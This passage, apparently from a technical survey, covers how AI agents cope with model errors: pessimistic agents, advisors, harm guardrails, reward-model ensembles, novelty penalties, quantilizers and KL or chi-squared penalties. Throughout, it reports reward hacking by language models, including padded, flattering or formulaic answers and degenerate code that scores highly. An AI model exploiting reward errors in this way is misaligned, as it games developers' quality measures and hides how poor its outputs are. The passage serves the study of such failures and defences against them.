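Cohen thinks a much lower β would be enough to prevent one important failure. Suppose an agent has two models that fit the past equally well. Its reward depends on how satisfied its operators are in the first model, and on which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard in the second. An agent that maximizes expected reward might seize the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent that keeps both models would assign this plan a low worst-case value, because seizing the keyboard leaves the operators dissatisfied. The designers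 don't need to know which model is right, but the agent must give enough weight to the one about satisfaction. Cohen and Hutter call this argument informal and say they haven't settled the matter.

### How avoidance preserves a bias

An agent that avoids an action gets no new data about it. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as information restriction*, call a consequence of this the hot stove effect. They suggest that people and organizations may appear risk-averse because learning itself favors repeating whatever has worked. Researchers often attribute this appearance to character or culture instead.

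Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 or −1 with equal probability, so its average reward is 0. An agent tries it once and tries again only if the first result was good. Half the time, the agent stops with an estimate of −1. Otherwise, it tries again and ends with an average of 1 or 0. Its final estimate averages −0.25, even though every reward was an unbiased sample. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell explains that an agent that pursues options with good estimates and avoids those with bad ones will correct its overestimates of value but not its underestimates. Denrell extends the theory to agents that choose the apparently worse option less often but don't avoid it completely.

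For a risk model, this means that false alarms persist. If the agent believes that *p* is 2% when it is really 0.1%, it will never take the novel action, so it won't discover its error. If it believes that *p* is 0.1% when it is really 2%, it will take the action and have a disaster about once in fifty attempts. It can then correct its estimate, provided it survives. After a long time, we should expect the remaining errors to be mostly false alarms, along with underestimates of dangers that haven't struck yet.

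A similar bias can arise in an algorithm that nobody designed to be cautious. Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, study ε-greedy learning, in which an agent usually picks the action with the best average payoff so far but picks at random with a small probability ε. They let ε shrink toward zero slowly enough that the agent never stops exploring. When the agent chooses between a guaranteed payoff of 0 and a random payoff that is symmetric around 0, the probability that it picks the guaranteed payoff approaches one. This happens because the agent rarely retries the random action after bad luck, so a low estimate of its payoff lasts a long time, while a high estimate is soon corrected because the agent keeps choosing that action.

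If the risky action is strictly better, the agent eventually learns to prefer it, but in simulations the bias lasted a long time. Haupt and Narayanan are concerned about lenders, who never learn whether an applicant they rejected would have repaid. A lending algorithm may therefore keep rejecting people whose credit records vary more, even if they are just as likely to repay.

One proposed correction gives more weight to payoffs from actions that the agent was unlikely to choose, dividing each payoff by the square root of the probability of choosing that action. Dividing by the probability itself would make each estimate unbiased, but in simulations it made the agent favor risk. A second proposed correction adds a bonus to actions with few records. The bonus makes sense for a lender that can afford a few bad loans, but it would be dangerous for an agent that could cause an irreversible disaster,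 because it encourages the agent to try the actions it knows least about.

A mentor can correct false alarms more safely, because a demonstration gives the agent data about an action it would have avoided. The warehouse robot got such data from the mentor's trips along the shortcut. However, the agent won't get data about actions that the mentor also avoids. Demonstrations may also mislead the agent if the mentor has information the agent lacks, as the operators did after checking the weather.

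### Avoiding traps with an advisor

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) shows why an agent may need help even if one of its hypotheses is true. Suppose action *a* gives a reward of 1 every time, while action *b* leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In a second environment, *a* and *b* are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in cannot find out safely, so no algorithm does well in both. Researchers usually assume that such traps don't exist, or they divide learning into episodes and count the loss from a trap only in the episode when the agent falls into it.

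Kosoy's agent can delegate any action to an advisor. The advisor must never enter a trap and must have at least a small probability of taking the best long-term action in every state. The agent has a finite number of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor. It draws one according to their probabilities, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a fixed number of steps, then draws again. It discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold. Before each action, it checks the remaining hypotheses. If the advisor would never take that action under at least one of them, the action might be a trap, so the agent delegates.

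In the example with two environments, the agent delegates its first action and sees whether the advisor takes *a* or *b*. Since the advisor never enters a trap, the agent learns which action is safe.

Unlike Cohen and Hutter, Kosoy proves how quickly the agent improves. If it plans 10,000 times further ahead, the bound on its total loss compared with the best policy grows 1,000 times, so the bound on loss per step falls to a tenth. The bound on the number of delegations grows only tenfold. The agent's performance also approaches that of the best possible policy, not just the mentor's. But the proof covers only finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses, and the designers must set the algorithm's parameters for a particular planning horizon. Kosoy's agent is also safe because its advisor avoids traps, rather than because it is pessimistic like Cohen and Hutter's.

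*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) continues this line of work. It notes that nearly all learning theory still assumes no single mistake is too harmful, and looks for conditions under which an agent that can ask a supervisor for help is guaranteed to avoid irreparable harm.

### A bound on the probability of harm

Bengio and colleagues, who include Cohen, apply similar ideas to their guardrail, which leaves the agent's planning unchanged.

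If the data are independent samples from a fixed distribution, the guardrail can use the hypothesis with the highest value of

(probability of the hypothesis) × (probability of harm under that hypothesis).

After enough data, this hypothesis will not underestimate the true risk. The theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed, and the rule can fail before that point. Suppose the guardrail gives 97% probability to *p* = 0.1% and 3% to the true *p* of 2%. Multiplying each probability by its *p* gives 0.00097 and 0.0006, so the guardrail uses 0.1% and underestimates the risk.

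An agent's data usually depend on its own actions, so Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound that doesn't require independent samples. The guardrail ranks the hypotheses by probability and keeps each one that has at least a fraction *f* of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest estimate of harm among those it kept. If *f* is below δ times the true hypothesis's initial probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ, this estimate is at least as high as the true risk for every action at every step. For example, if the true hypothesis starts at 1% and δ is 5%, *f* must be below 0.05%.

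One experiment tested these guardrails on a simulated agent that chose among ten actions with unknown average rewards. Any reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the run, which represented a conflict between profit and safety. With *f* close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With *f* close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. A guardrail with a large *f* overestimated the risk of most actions, but usually underestimated it for actions with a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

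Even a guardrail that used the true risks allowed many explosions when its limit was 10% per action. A run could last 25 steps, and a 10% risk at every step would give a 93% chance of an explosion. A limit that seems strict for one action can therefore allow far too much risk over many actions.

The guardrail might also learn from faulty records of harm. As long as the recording works, the hypothesis that a signal shows actual harm and the hypothesis that it shows only recorded harm predict the same data. If *f* is small enough, the guardrail probably keeps both. If tampering with the records counts as harm under the first, the guardrail could block the first attempt to tamper.

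Bengio and colleagues don't settle how to keep the guardrail from being far too cautious, but they suggest using a mentor who demonstrates harmless behavior. They also expect to approximate the probabilities with neural networks. The theorems don't cover the networks' errors, so an agent's search could still find those errors.

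## Do ensembles and penalties catch errors that reward models share?

Developers who distrust a single reward model often train several and lower the score of any output on which the models disagree. This helps with errors that only some of the models make. But when all of them make the same error, they don't disagree, so the output keeps its score and a search for the highest score can still select it. A newer kind of penalty lowers the scores of unfamiliar outputs instead. It can catch some shared errors, but probably not those that also occur in familiar outputs.

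### What disagreement measures

Suppose a developer trains *K* reward models to score answers to a prompt. Write *q*(*x*) for the true quality of answer *x*. The score from model *k* is then

*r*ₖ(*x*) = *q*(*x*) + *b*(*x*) + *e*ₖ(*x*).

Here *b*(*x*) is the shared error, which is the same for every model, and *e*ₖ(*x*) is the individual error of model *k*. Subtracting one model's score from another's cancels both *q* and *b*, so disagreement depends only on the individual errors. The usual ways of combining the scores give:

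- Mean: *q*(*x*) + *b*(*x*) + the average individual error
- Minimum: *q*(*x*) + *b*(*x*) + the lowest individual error
- Mean minus λ times the variance: *q*(*x*) + *b*(*x*) + the average individual error − λ × the variance of the individual errors

All three contain *b*(*x*) in full. In the two-action example, ten models trained on the dry-weather records all estimate the novel action's value at about 1.898, when its true value is −0.04. If their individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the lowest of the ten estimates averages 1.74, still well above the routine action's value of 1. A variance penalty would change the choice only if λ exceeded about 90. A penalty that large would lower the score of a harmless action with the same spread by just as much.

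*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* works out how much an ensemble can help. If the shared error has variance σ_b² and each individual error has variance σ_e², all independent, then

- variance of the mean score's error = σ_b² + σ_e²/*K*
- average disagreement = σ_e² × (*K* − 1)/*K*.

Adding models shrinks only the σ_e²/*K* term. If both variances are 1, ten models reduce the error only as much as 1.8 independent models would, and no number of models can do better than two independent ones. Models can also disagree widely even when their mean is quite accurate. This happens with σ_b = 0.1, σ_e = 2 and a hundred models, because their individual errors nearly cancel in the mean.

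As with repeated estimates from one model, the developer can't separate *q*(*x*) from *b*(*x*) using the scores alone. If ten models all give an answer 8 out of 10, it may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 3 and all ten models overrate it by 5. The developer needs evidence from outside the ensemble to tell which.

That evidence can also be misleading if the developer uses a stronger judge in place of the truth. If the judge scores an answer 2 points too low, all ten models will appear to share a 2-point error. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* proposes measuring the models' errors against two different judges and calculating the covariance between the two sets of measurements. The judges' own errors then cancel, provided they are independent of each other and of the models' errors. That independence is more plausible when the judges are a language model and a program that checks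 answers exactly than when they are two similar language models.

### How the score can rise while quality falls

In best-of-*N* selection, a language model writes *N* answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one the reward model scores highest. A larger *N* means a stronger search.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) analyzes the case where scores and true quality follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. If we measure both in standard deviations from their averages, the chosen answer's true quality averages ρ times its score. Quality therefore keeps rising with *N*, as in the earlier example with normally distributed noise. With ρ = 0.5, the developer needs about 31 answers to do as well as someone who picks the best of four by true quality.

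Quality can fall only if the relationship between score and quality is different at the top, with most of the highest scores going to bad answers. Suppose 99% of answers are ordinary, with a true quality that averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model scores them correctly. The other 1% are padded answers with a true quality of −2, but the reward model gives them a 4 because of the padding.

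| *N* | Average score of the chosen answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| 16 | 2.10 | 1.21 |
| 64 | 3.13 | 0.29 |
| 256 | 3.91 | −1.59 |

Increasing *N* at first mostly gives the developer better ordinary answers to choose from, and later mostly raises the chance that one of the answers is padded. If all five members of an ensemble give padded answers a 4, the table is the same for the ensemble, whether the developer uses the mean or the minimum. If only one member does, the mean score of a padded answer is −0.8, and an ordinary answer will usually beat it.

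In a 2022 paper on reward model overoptimization, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a stronger "gold" reward model in place of human judgment and optimized against weaker ones. As optimization continued, the weaker models' scores kept rising, while the gold score peaked and then fell.

A gold reward model may itself be wrong, so Reddy and Karmakar used tasks whose answers a computer can check. In each of 60 tasks, the goal was to find a hidden program made of four arithmetic steps, such as "add 1" or "square". The true reward was the share of eight test inputs for which a candidate program gave the right output. There were two verifiers. One ran the candidates. The other was a simple statistical model, trained on 1,000 labeled random programs per task, that predicted the reward from a program's length and from which steps and pairs of adjacent steps it contained.

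At *N* = 1, the average true reward was 0.08 with either verifier. With the verifier that ran the programs, it reached 0.83 at *N* = 2,048. With the learned verifier, it peaked near *N* = 512 and fell to 0.10 at *N* = 2,048, even though the predicted reward kept rising.

This demonstration is clear, but it used a very small problem and a deliberately weak verifier. The collapse did not recur in a larger version with about ten billion possible programs. There, true reward with the weak verifier leveled off, at 0.19 with *N* = 256 and 0.18 with *N* = 4,096. With a stronger learned verifier, true reward kept rising, from 0.06 to 0.36, although at *N* = 4,096 it was only 59% of the reward achieved by running the programs. A better reward model can therefore improve results substantially, at least for searches of this size.

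Reddy and Karmakar also had two language models judge real Python code without running it. When the weaker judge picked from 2 programs, its choices were on average 84% as good as the best available, and with 32 programs this fell to 73%. The stronger judge's score fell from 86% to 82%, a difference small enough to be chance. The weaker judge's largest overrating among 32 attempts at a problem averaged 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though none of the code was written to deceive it.

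Reinforcement learning caused a much worse failure. Reddy and Karmakar trained a small language model to write code that scored well on a simple, fixed reward model. The reward model's score rose from 0.44 to 0.62, but the reward from running the code peaked at 0.62 and then fell to 0.06 as the language model began writing tiny, useless programs. This result comes from a single training run.

### What the ensemble studies found

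In 2023, Thomas Coste and colleagues tested whether ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking, which means raising the score by exploiting a reward model's errors instead of improving the output. They combined the models' scores in three ways, using the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The last two rules, which are pessimistic, reduced reward hacking. The preference labels were synthetic, so the models couldn't learn a shared error from the consistent mistakes of human raters.

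In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a more cautious conclusion. Their three tasks were summarizing online posts, writing factually accurate summaries and answering as a helpful assistant, and two of the three used human preference data. Developers usually build a reward model by pretraining a language model on a large body of text and then fine-tuning it on preference data. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each one five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size.

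The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data but differed much more on the outputs that best-of-*N* selection picked. When one model was used to pick an output, models with a different pretraining seed rated that output much lower than the first model did. Models with the same pretraining seed as the first model rated it higher than those with a different seed, which suggests that they shared some of the first model's errors. Larger models showed the same gap.

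Ensembles of five reward models with different pretraining seeds worked better than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning, and both beat single models. Using the lowest of the models' scores did worse overall than using the mean, the median or the mean minus the standard deviation.

Reward models' scores need a common baseline before they can be combined. A model trained only on comparisons learns which of two answers to a prompt is better, and adding a constant to all its scores for that prompt doesn't change the comparison. If the constant differs between models, taking the minimum score selects the model with the lowest constant. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by pulling the sum of each pair's scores toward zero during training.

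Even the best ensembles didn't eliminate reward hacking. The language model wrote summaries that were too short when trained for factual accuracy and too long when trained for summary quality. The assistant overused formulaic answer formats. In one example, every reward model gave a good score to a long reply that didn't answer the question. In another, only one model gave a good score to an off-topic reply, so combining the scores would have corrected the error.

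These failures are hard to measure for the same reason. Eisenstein and colleagues first evaluated the outputs with a larger reward model, but that model had been trained on the same preference data and might have shared the errors. They therefore also used a separate language model to compare the outputs.

Ensembles work well where the models have no data and their predictions differ. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes a small simulated environment where single neural networks gave very high rewards to some states outside their training data. New agents trained on these rewards could fail by pursuing those states. An ensemble of five networks tended to give lower peak rewards, and every new agent trained on it did at least as well as the original agent that had supplied the data. The errors were mostly specific to individual networks, so combining the networks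 reduced them. Ensembles of world-models also reduce individual errors but not shared ones.

### One formula for the penalties

The mean, the minimum and the variance penalty look like three separate rules of thumb. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive them all from a distributional reward model, which gives a probability distribution over an output's reward instead of a single score. As in Hansen and Sargent's approach, an adversary can worsen this distribution but pays β times the relative entropy. The output's effective reward is then

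−β × log E[e^(−*r*/β)].

This is the entropic risk measure for gains. With a very large β it approaches the mean, and as β approaches zero it approaches the lowest score that has any probability. If the distribution is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the effective reward is exactly

μ − σ²/(2β),

which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). Reinforcement learning for language models usually already has a coefficient that penalizes movement away from the original model. Hahami and colleagues suggest using the same number for β, so that developers don't have to tune λ separately. They acknowledge that the two coefficients have different purposes and needn't be equal.

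The variance penalty can be inaccurate when the scores aren't normally distributed. Suppose eight reward models score an answer 2 and two score it −1. With β = 10, the exact formula and the variance penalty both give 1.32. With β = 0.25, the exact formula gives −0.60, but the variance penalty gives −1.8, which is lower than any of the ten scores. The variance is also hard to estimate from a few models. With five, the typical error in the estimate is about 71% of the true variance.

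Hahami and colleagues support these claims with mathematics and an illustration of a ten-member ensemble, rather than with tests of which rule works best on trained reward models. They argue that the minimum can do worse than the mean because it discards everything about the distribution except its lowest point.

The formula also shows why tuning the penalty can't remove a shared error. If every model scores an answer too high by *b*, the effective reward is too high by *b* for any β. But the distribution in the formula doesn't have to come from an ensemble. Suppose all the models give a padded answer a 4, but the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that it deserves a −2. With β = 1, including that possibility lowers the effective reward from 4 to 0.28. This protects against the shared error only because the developer already suspected it.

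Hahami and colleagues note that the distribution must be calibrated, and that standard training makes this harder. It records only which answer won, so it treats a preference held with 51% confidence the same as one held with 99% confidence. They recommend keeping the raters' confidence and training on it. This would better capture how unsure the raters are, but the model would still learn errors that raters confidently share.

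### Penalizing unfamiliar outputs

Shared errors may be most common on outputs unlike anything in the training data, so a developer could penalize unfamiliarity directly. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, do this with a single reward model. Their method has four steps:

1. Have the language model write answers to a set of training prompts. Nobody needs to label these answers.
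2. Train a second network, the predictor, to reproduce the reward model's internal features (the numbers it computes partway through scoring) for those answers.
3. For each new answer, measure the squared difference between the predicted features and the real ones.
4. Subtract λ times this difference from the reward, and keep the answer with the highest result.

The predictor should be accurate on answers like those it trained on and inaccurate on others. Researchers have long used this kind of prediction error for the opposite purpose, to reward an agent for exploring unfamiliar situations.

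Yu and colleagues prove that the penalty helps in a simplified setting. They treat each answer as a point in a high-dimensional space, drawn from a normal distribution. Familiar answers vary along only a few dimensions. The true reward is linear and depends only on these familiar dimensions. The learned reward is also linear and matches the true reward exactly along them, so all of its errors come from the unfamiliar dimensions.

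Under these assumptions, with a suitable λ and a large enough predictor, the penalized choice is on average worse than the best available answer by at most a fixed amount, however large *N* is. The quality of the best answer keeps growing with *N*, so this loss becomes negligible by comparison. Ordinary best-of-*N* selection loses a constant fraction of that quality, which is 29% if the error varies as much between answers as the true reward does.

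The theorem assumes that *b*(*x*) in the decomposition is 0 for every familiar answer. If the reward model were also wrong along a familiar dimension, the penalty would not detect the error.

The experiments used a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and problems with known answers. Yu and colleagues trained the predictor only on answers to grade-school math problems, then tested it on grade-school math, harder math and a set of varied reasoning tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best *N*, then at *N* = 512.

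| Test | Reward model only | Reward model with penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| Harder math (MATH-500) | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| Varied reasoning (BigBench-Hard) | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

On grade-school math, the penalty raised accuracy by 9.6 percentage points at *N* = 512 and by 3.3 points at the best *N*. On the other two tests, the developer would have done better to ignore the reward model and pick the most familiar answer. Yu and colleagues think the reward model was relying on misleading signs of quality on those tests. The penalty made the drop in accuracy on the reasoning tasks smaller, but accuracy still fell from 18.5% to 11.0%.

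The penalty's effectiveness depended on which features the predictor learned to reproduce. When it learned those of a random network instead of the reward model's, accuracy on grade-school math at *N* = 512 never rose above 74.9%. More accurate predictors also tended to make the penalty less effective, because they could reproduce the features of unfamiliar answers too.

Part of the improvement probably came from formatting. The prompt asked for the final number after a special marker, and Yu and colleagues note that some answers to easy problems were right but didn't follow this format. Favoring typical answers filters those out, which is useful but is weaker evidence that the method can recognize bad reasoning.

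### Which biases look unfamiliar?

Reward models can learn from ordinary training data to prefer long or flattering answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how training compresses many human preferences into a single score. Features that are easy to measure and often accompany human approval, such as long answers, deference or an authoritative tone, can then dominate the score. Because these features are common in the training data, an answer that has them may not look unusual.

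A novelty penalty may still limit how far a search can exploit such a bias. Suppose a reward model adds 1 point for every 100 words, and familiar answers have between 100 and 300 words. A padded answer of 300 words gains 2 points over an equally good answer of 100 words, and the penalty is small for both, so the padded answer wins. An answer of 2,000 words gains 19 points, but a strong enough penalty will rule it out because it is unfamiliar. The developer then gets answers that are somewhat too long, but not thousands of words long.

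Yu and colleagues' reward model gave one of its highest scores to a long, wrong answer to a problem about laundry, and the penalty moved that answer to 996th place out of 1,000. But the answer also lacked the required format, which they think is probably why it looked unfamiliar. So we can't tell from this example whether the penalty would have caught a long, wrong answer in the right format.

The ensemble results give some reason to doubt that a novelty penalty would catch errors that reward models share. Eisenstein and colleagues found that summaries became too long and assistants' answers became formulaic even when the ensemble's members had different pretraining seeds. Disagreement between members missed these biases, but a novelty penalty measures something else, so the result doesn't show that it would miss them too. A direct test would compare equally correct answers that differ in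 length or flattery and check whether the penalty cancels the reward model's preference.

Flattery could be harder to catch than length. The predictor learns what is typical from the language model's own answers, good or bad. If most of those answers already flatter people, the predictor will treat flattery as typical, and the penalty could even be smaller for a flattering answer than for a blunt, honest one.

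The same problem arises for the agent trained on dry-weather records. If its risk model takes the weather as an input, a novelty penalty can steer the agent toward the routine action on a wet day, because wet days are unlike the training data. But if the records left out the weather, the model can't distinguish wet days from dry ones, so the penalty stays low on wet days, when the novel action is dangerous.

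## Does limiting optimization help when the errors are unknown?

The remedies so far mostly change how an agent scores its actions. Another approach limits how far the agent can depart from some trusted behavior to get a high score. This can bound the expected harm even if nobody knows where the model is wrong, but only if the trusted behavior rarely causes harm. Even then, the bound is often too weak for serious disasters. Developers of language models mostly use a different limit, a penalty on KL divergence, which gives no such bound.

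### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in a 2016 paper. It ranks actions drawn from a trusted distribution by estimated value, then picks at random from the top fraction *q*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarizes the proposal, suggests using a distribution that weights each action by how likely a person is to take it. With *q* = 1, the quantilizer imitates people. As *q* shrinks toward zero, it approaches an agent that picks the action with the highest estimated value among those a person might take.

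Write *D*(*a*) for the probability of action *a* under the trusted distribution and *Q*(*a*) for its probability under the quantilizer. The top fraction has a total probability of *q*, so choosing only from it multiplies the probability of each action there by 1/*q*. An action on the boundary gets less than that, and every lower action gets zero. So *Q*(*a*) is never more than *D*(*a*)/*q*. If *h*(*a*) is the harm from an action and is never negative, then

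Σ *Q*(*a*) × *h*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ *D*(*a*) × *h*(*a*).

The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times that of the trusted distribution. The model's estimates determine which actions are in the top fraction but don't appear in the inequality, so the bound holds wherever the model errs, even if an adversary chose the errors. Taylor also showed that no other policy with the same limit on *Q*(*a*)/*D*(*a*) has a higher estimated value.

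Suppose human operators take the novel action from the two-action example in one decision out of 200 and the routine action otherwise. The novel action has a 2% chance of disaster, so the operators cause a disaster in one decision out of 10,000. With *q* = 1%, the bound on the quantilizer's disaster rate is 1%. Its model estimates *p* at 0.1% and so ranks the novel action first. That action makes up half of the top 1%, so the quantilizer takes it half the time.

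| Agent | Takes the novel action | Disaster rate | Average value | Average value if *p* really were 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator (*q* = 100%) | 0.5% | 0.01% | 0.995 | 1.004 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 10% | 5% | 0.1% | 0.948 | 1.045 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 1% | 50% | 1% | 0.480 | 1.449 |
| Maximizer | 100% | 2% | −0.040 | 1.898 |

Both quantilizers have exactly the disaster rate that the bound allows. A rate of 1% is too high here because a disaster causes a loss of 100, so the expected loss per decision is 1, which equals the routine action's entire payoff. If *q* were 0.01%, the bound would be 100% and would guarantee nothing.

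Best-of-*N* selection has a similar limit. An action can be chosen only if it is among the *N* draws, so selection multiplies its probability by at most *N*. Choosing the best of 100 draws therefore has the same bound as a quantilizer with *q* = 1%.

### The same limit in CVaR

CVaR also limits reweighting, since its imagined adversary can multiply the modeled probability of each outcome by at most 1/α. CVaR allows for a limited error in the model, while a quantilizer limits how far the agent can act on an error of any size.

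CVaR's guarantee requires that no outcome is more than 1/α times as likely as the model estimates, but it makes no assumption about how people behave. The quantilizer's bound holds however wrong the model is, provided that the trusted distribution rarely causes harm.

If the model assigns disaster a probability of zero, an agent using CVaR takes the novel action at every α and has a 2% disaster rate. The quantilizers in the table behave as before. But if the operators are reckless and take the novel action half the time, a quantilizer with *q* = 10% will always take it, while an agent using CVaR with α = 0.05 and a modeled *p* of 0.1% will refuse it.

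### Hidden benefits and a mixed test

The quantilizer's bound can fail if the model also misses benefits. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, assumes only that the unmodeled effects of the operators' trusted actions are acceptable on average. Suppose 1% of these actions have an unmodeled benefit of 100 and another 1% have an unmodeled harm of 100. The effects average zero, but a quantilizer with *q* = 1% might pick only the harmful actions. A weaker guarantee remains if the benefits have an upper limit, but Carey proves that only pure imitation has any guarantee when neither benefits nor harms are limited. Developers can avoid this problem by measuring the operators' disaster rate directly, so that benefits can't offset harms.

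Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to travel forward but was rewarded for leaning forward, so an agent that maximized the reward leaned over and fell. The quantilizers achieved more of the true goal than the maximizers on all three tasks. A quantilizer with *q* = 1% also did much better at hopping than plain imitation of human players, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including a pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. The trained networks only approximated an exact quantilizer, so these results test the method as developers could use it and don't contradict the theorem.

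### KL penalties and heavy tails

Most implementations of RLHF as of 2026 penalize KL divergence from a reference model, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The trained policy π maximizes

(average reward) − β × KL(π, π₀),

where π₀ is the reference policy and the KL divergence is the average of log(π/π₀) over the new policy's outputs. A quantilizer with *q* = 1% has a KL divergence of log 100, or 4.6, from its trusted distribution.

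A policy with a much smaller KL divergence than the quantilizer can be far more dangerous. Suppose the reference model writes a harmful answer once in a million times. If a new policy writes it 10% of the time and otherwise behaves as before, its KL divergence is only 1.06, but the answer is 100,000 times as likely. The quantilizer could make it at most 100 times as likely. *ARMOR* (2026) similarly notes that a KL penalty can still let a language model collapse onto a few high-reward patterns.

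Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the problem can be much worse when reward errors have a heavy tail. A quantity *X* has a heavy tail if, for every *s* > 0,

e^(*sx*) × P(*X* > *x*) → ∞ as *x* → ∞.

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding *x* falls more slowly than any exponential as *x* grows. This is true when the probability falls as 1/*x*³, for example, but not for a normal distribution, which has a light tail.

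The theorem concerns a measured reward with a heavy tail under the reference policy. For any target, however high, and any KL limit above zero, there is a policy whose average measured reward exceeds the target while its KL divergence stays below the limit. The proof constructs such a policy:

1. Pick a high score *t* and a constant *c*.
2. Raise the probability of scoring above *t* to *c*/*t*, keeping the relative probabilities on each side of *t* the same.
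3. Each of these outputs scores more than *t*, so together they add at least about *c* to the average.
4. The KL divergence is about (*c*/*t*) × log[(*c*/*t*) / P(score > *t*)]. With a heavy tail, −log P(score > *t*) grows more slowly than *t*, so the KL divergence shrinks to zero as *t* rises.

For example, take *c* = 10 and a reference policy that scores above *t* with probability 1/*t*³.

| Score *t* | Reference probability of exceeding *t* | New probability | Gain in average measured reward | KL divergence |
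|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | about 15 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | about 15 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | about 15 | 0.0003 |

The policy in the last row changes only about one output in 100,000, so its average true value can hardly improve unless that output is extraordinarily good. Kwa and colleagues prove that if true value has a light tail, any gain in its average disappears as the KL divergence approaches zero. The measured reward can still be arbitrarily high, but the increase is then entirely due to error.

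The theorem shows that such policies exist, though training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues point out that many other policies also score highly, and that the result depends on how training proceeds.

With light tails, a small KL divergence does limit the gain in measured reward. If the error is also independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises average true value without limit. Suppose true value and error are both normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best policy for a given penalty weight β then has an average true value of 1/β and an average error of 1/β, so half of the measured gain is real. Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.1 raises average true value from 2 to 10 and the KL divergence from 4 to 100.

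Independence is a strong assumption. Kwa and colleagues give an example where the reward is right on average for outputs of every quality, but its errors are concentrated in mediocre outputs. True value has a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for mediocre outputs, defined as those with a true value between −1 and 1, and all other outputs are scored exactly. Nearly all the highest scores then go to mediocre outputs. Kwa and colleagues say that selecting for ever higher scores brings the average true value to 0. The average actually levels off at 1, because the selection still favors the better mediocre outputs.

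Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models on samples of 16,000 to 30,000 texts. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one set was ambiguous. A search for texts with extreme scores found none that a policy could exploit without a large KL divergence. Using the best of them 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Even so, the gold score eventually fell in the experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on true value, in which case light tails are not enough to make a KL penalty safe.

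Heavy-tailed errors can also make a quantilizer useless. If the error is independent of the true value and has a much heavier tail, the outputs with the very highest scores are on average no better than ordinary ones. As *q* shrinks, the quantilizer's bound on harm weakens and its benefit disappears.

### The chi-squared penalty

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes replacing KL divergence with chi-squared (χ²) divergence. This is the average of π/π₀ − 1 over the new policy's behavior, so it uses the ratio itself where KL divergence uses its logarithm. A quantilizer with *q* = 1% has a χ² divergence of 99. The three policies in the heavy-tail table have χ² divergences of about 10,000, 100,000 and 100 million, so a χ² penalty would rule them out. The penalty fails for even heavier tails. If the probability of exceeding *t* were 1/*t*^1.5, the same construction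 would make the χ² divergence shrink to zero as well.

Laidlaw and colleagues also base their penalty on occupancy measures, meaning how often each policy reaches each state and takes each action there. A KL penalty usually compares the probabilities of actions in each state instead. In one of their simulations, a policy gives a diabetes patient slightly less insulin at each step, so the usual comparison rates it as close to the reference policy. But the small changes add up and push the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range, which makes the two policies' occupancy measures clearly different.

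Their theorem assumes that the measured reward has a correlation of *r* with the true reward over the reference policy's behavior. Measuring both gains in standard deviations under the reference policy,

true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × [measured gain − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²)].

With *r* = 0.8 and χ² = 4, the theorem guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5 when the measured gain is 1.6, but it doesn't guarantee any improvement when the measured gain is below 1.2. A policy with a positive guarantee may not exist, but if training finds one, the true reward must have risen.

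The table shows the median true reward in four simulations, with traffic and glucose in thousands. Higher is better.

| Training | Traffic control | Pandemic policy | Glucose control | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
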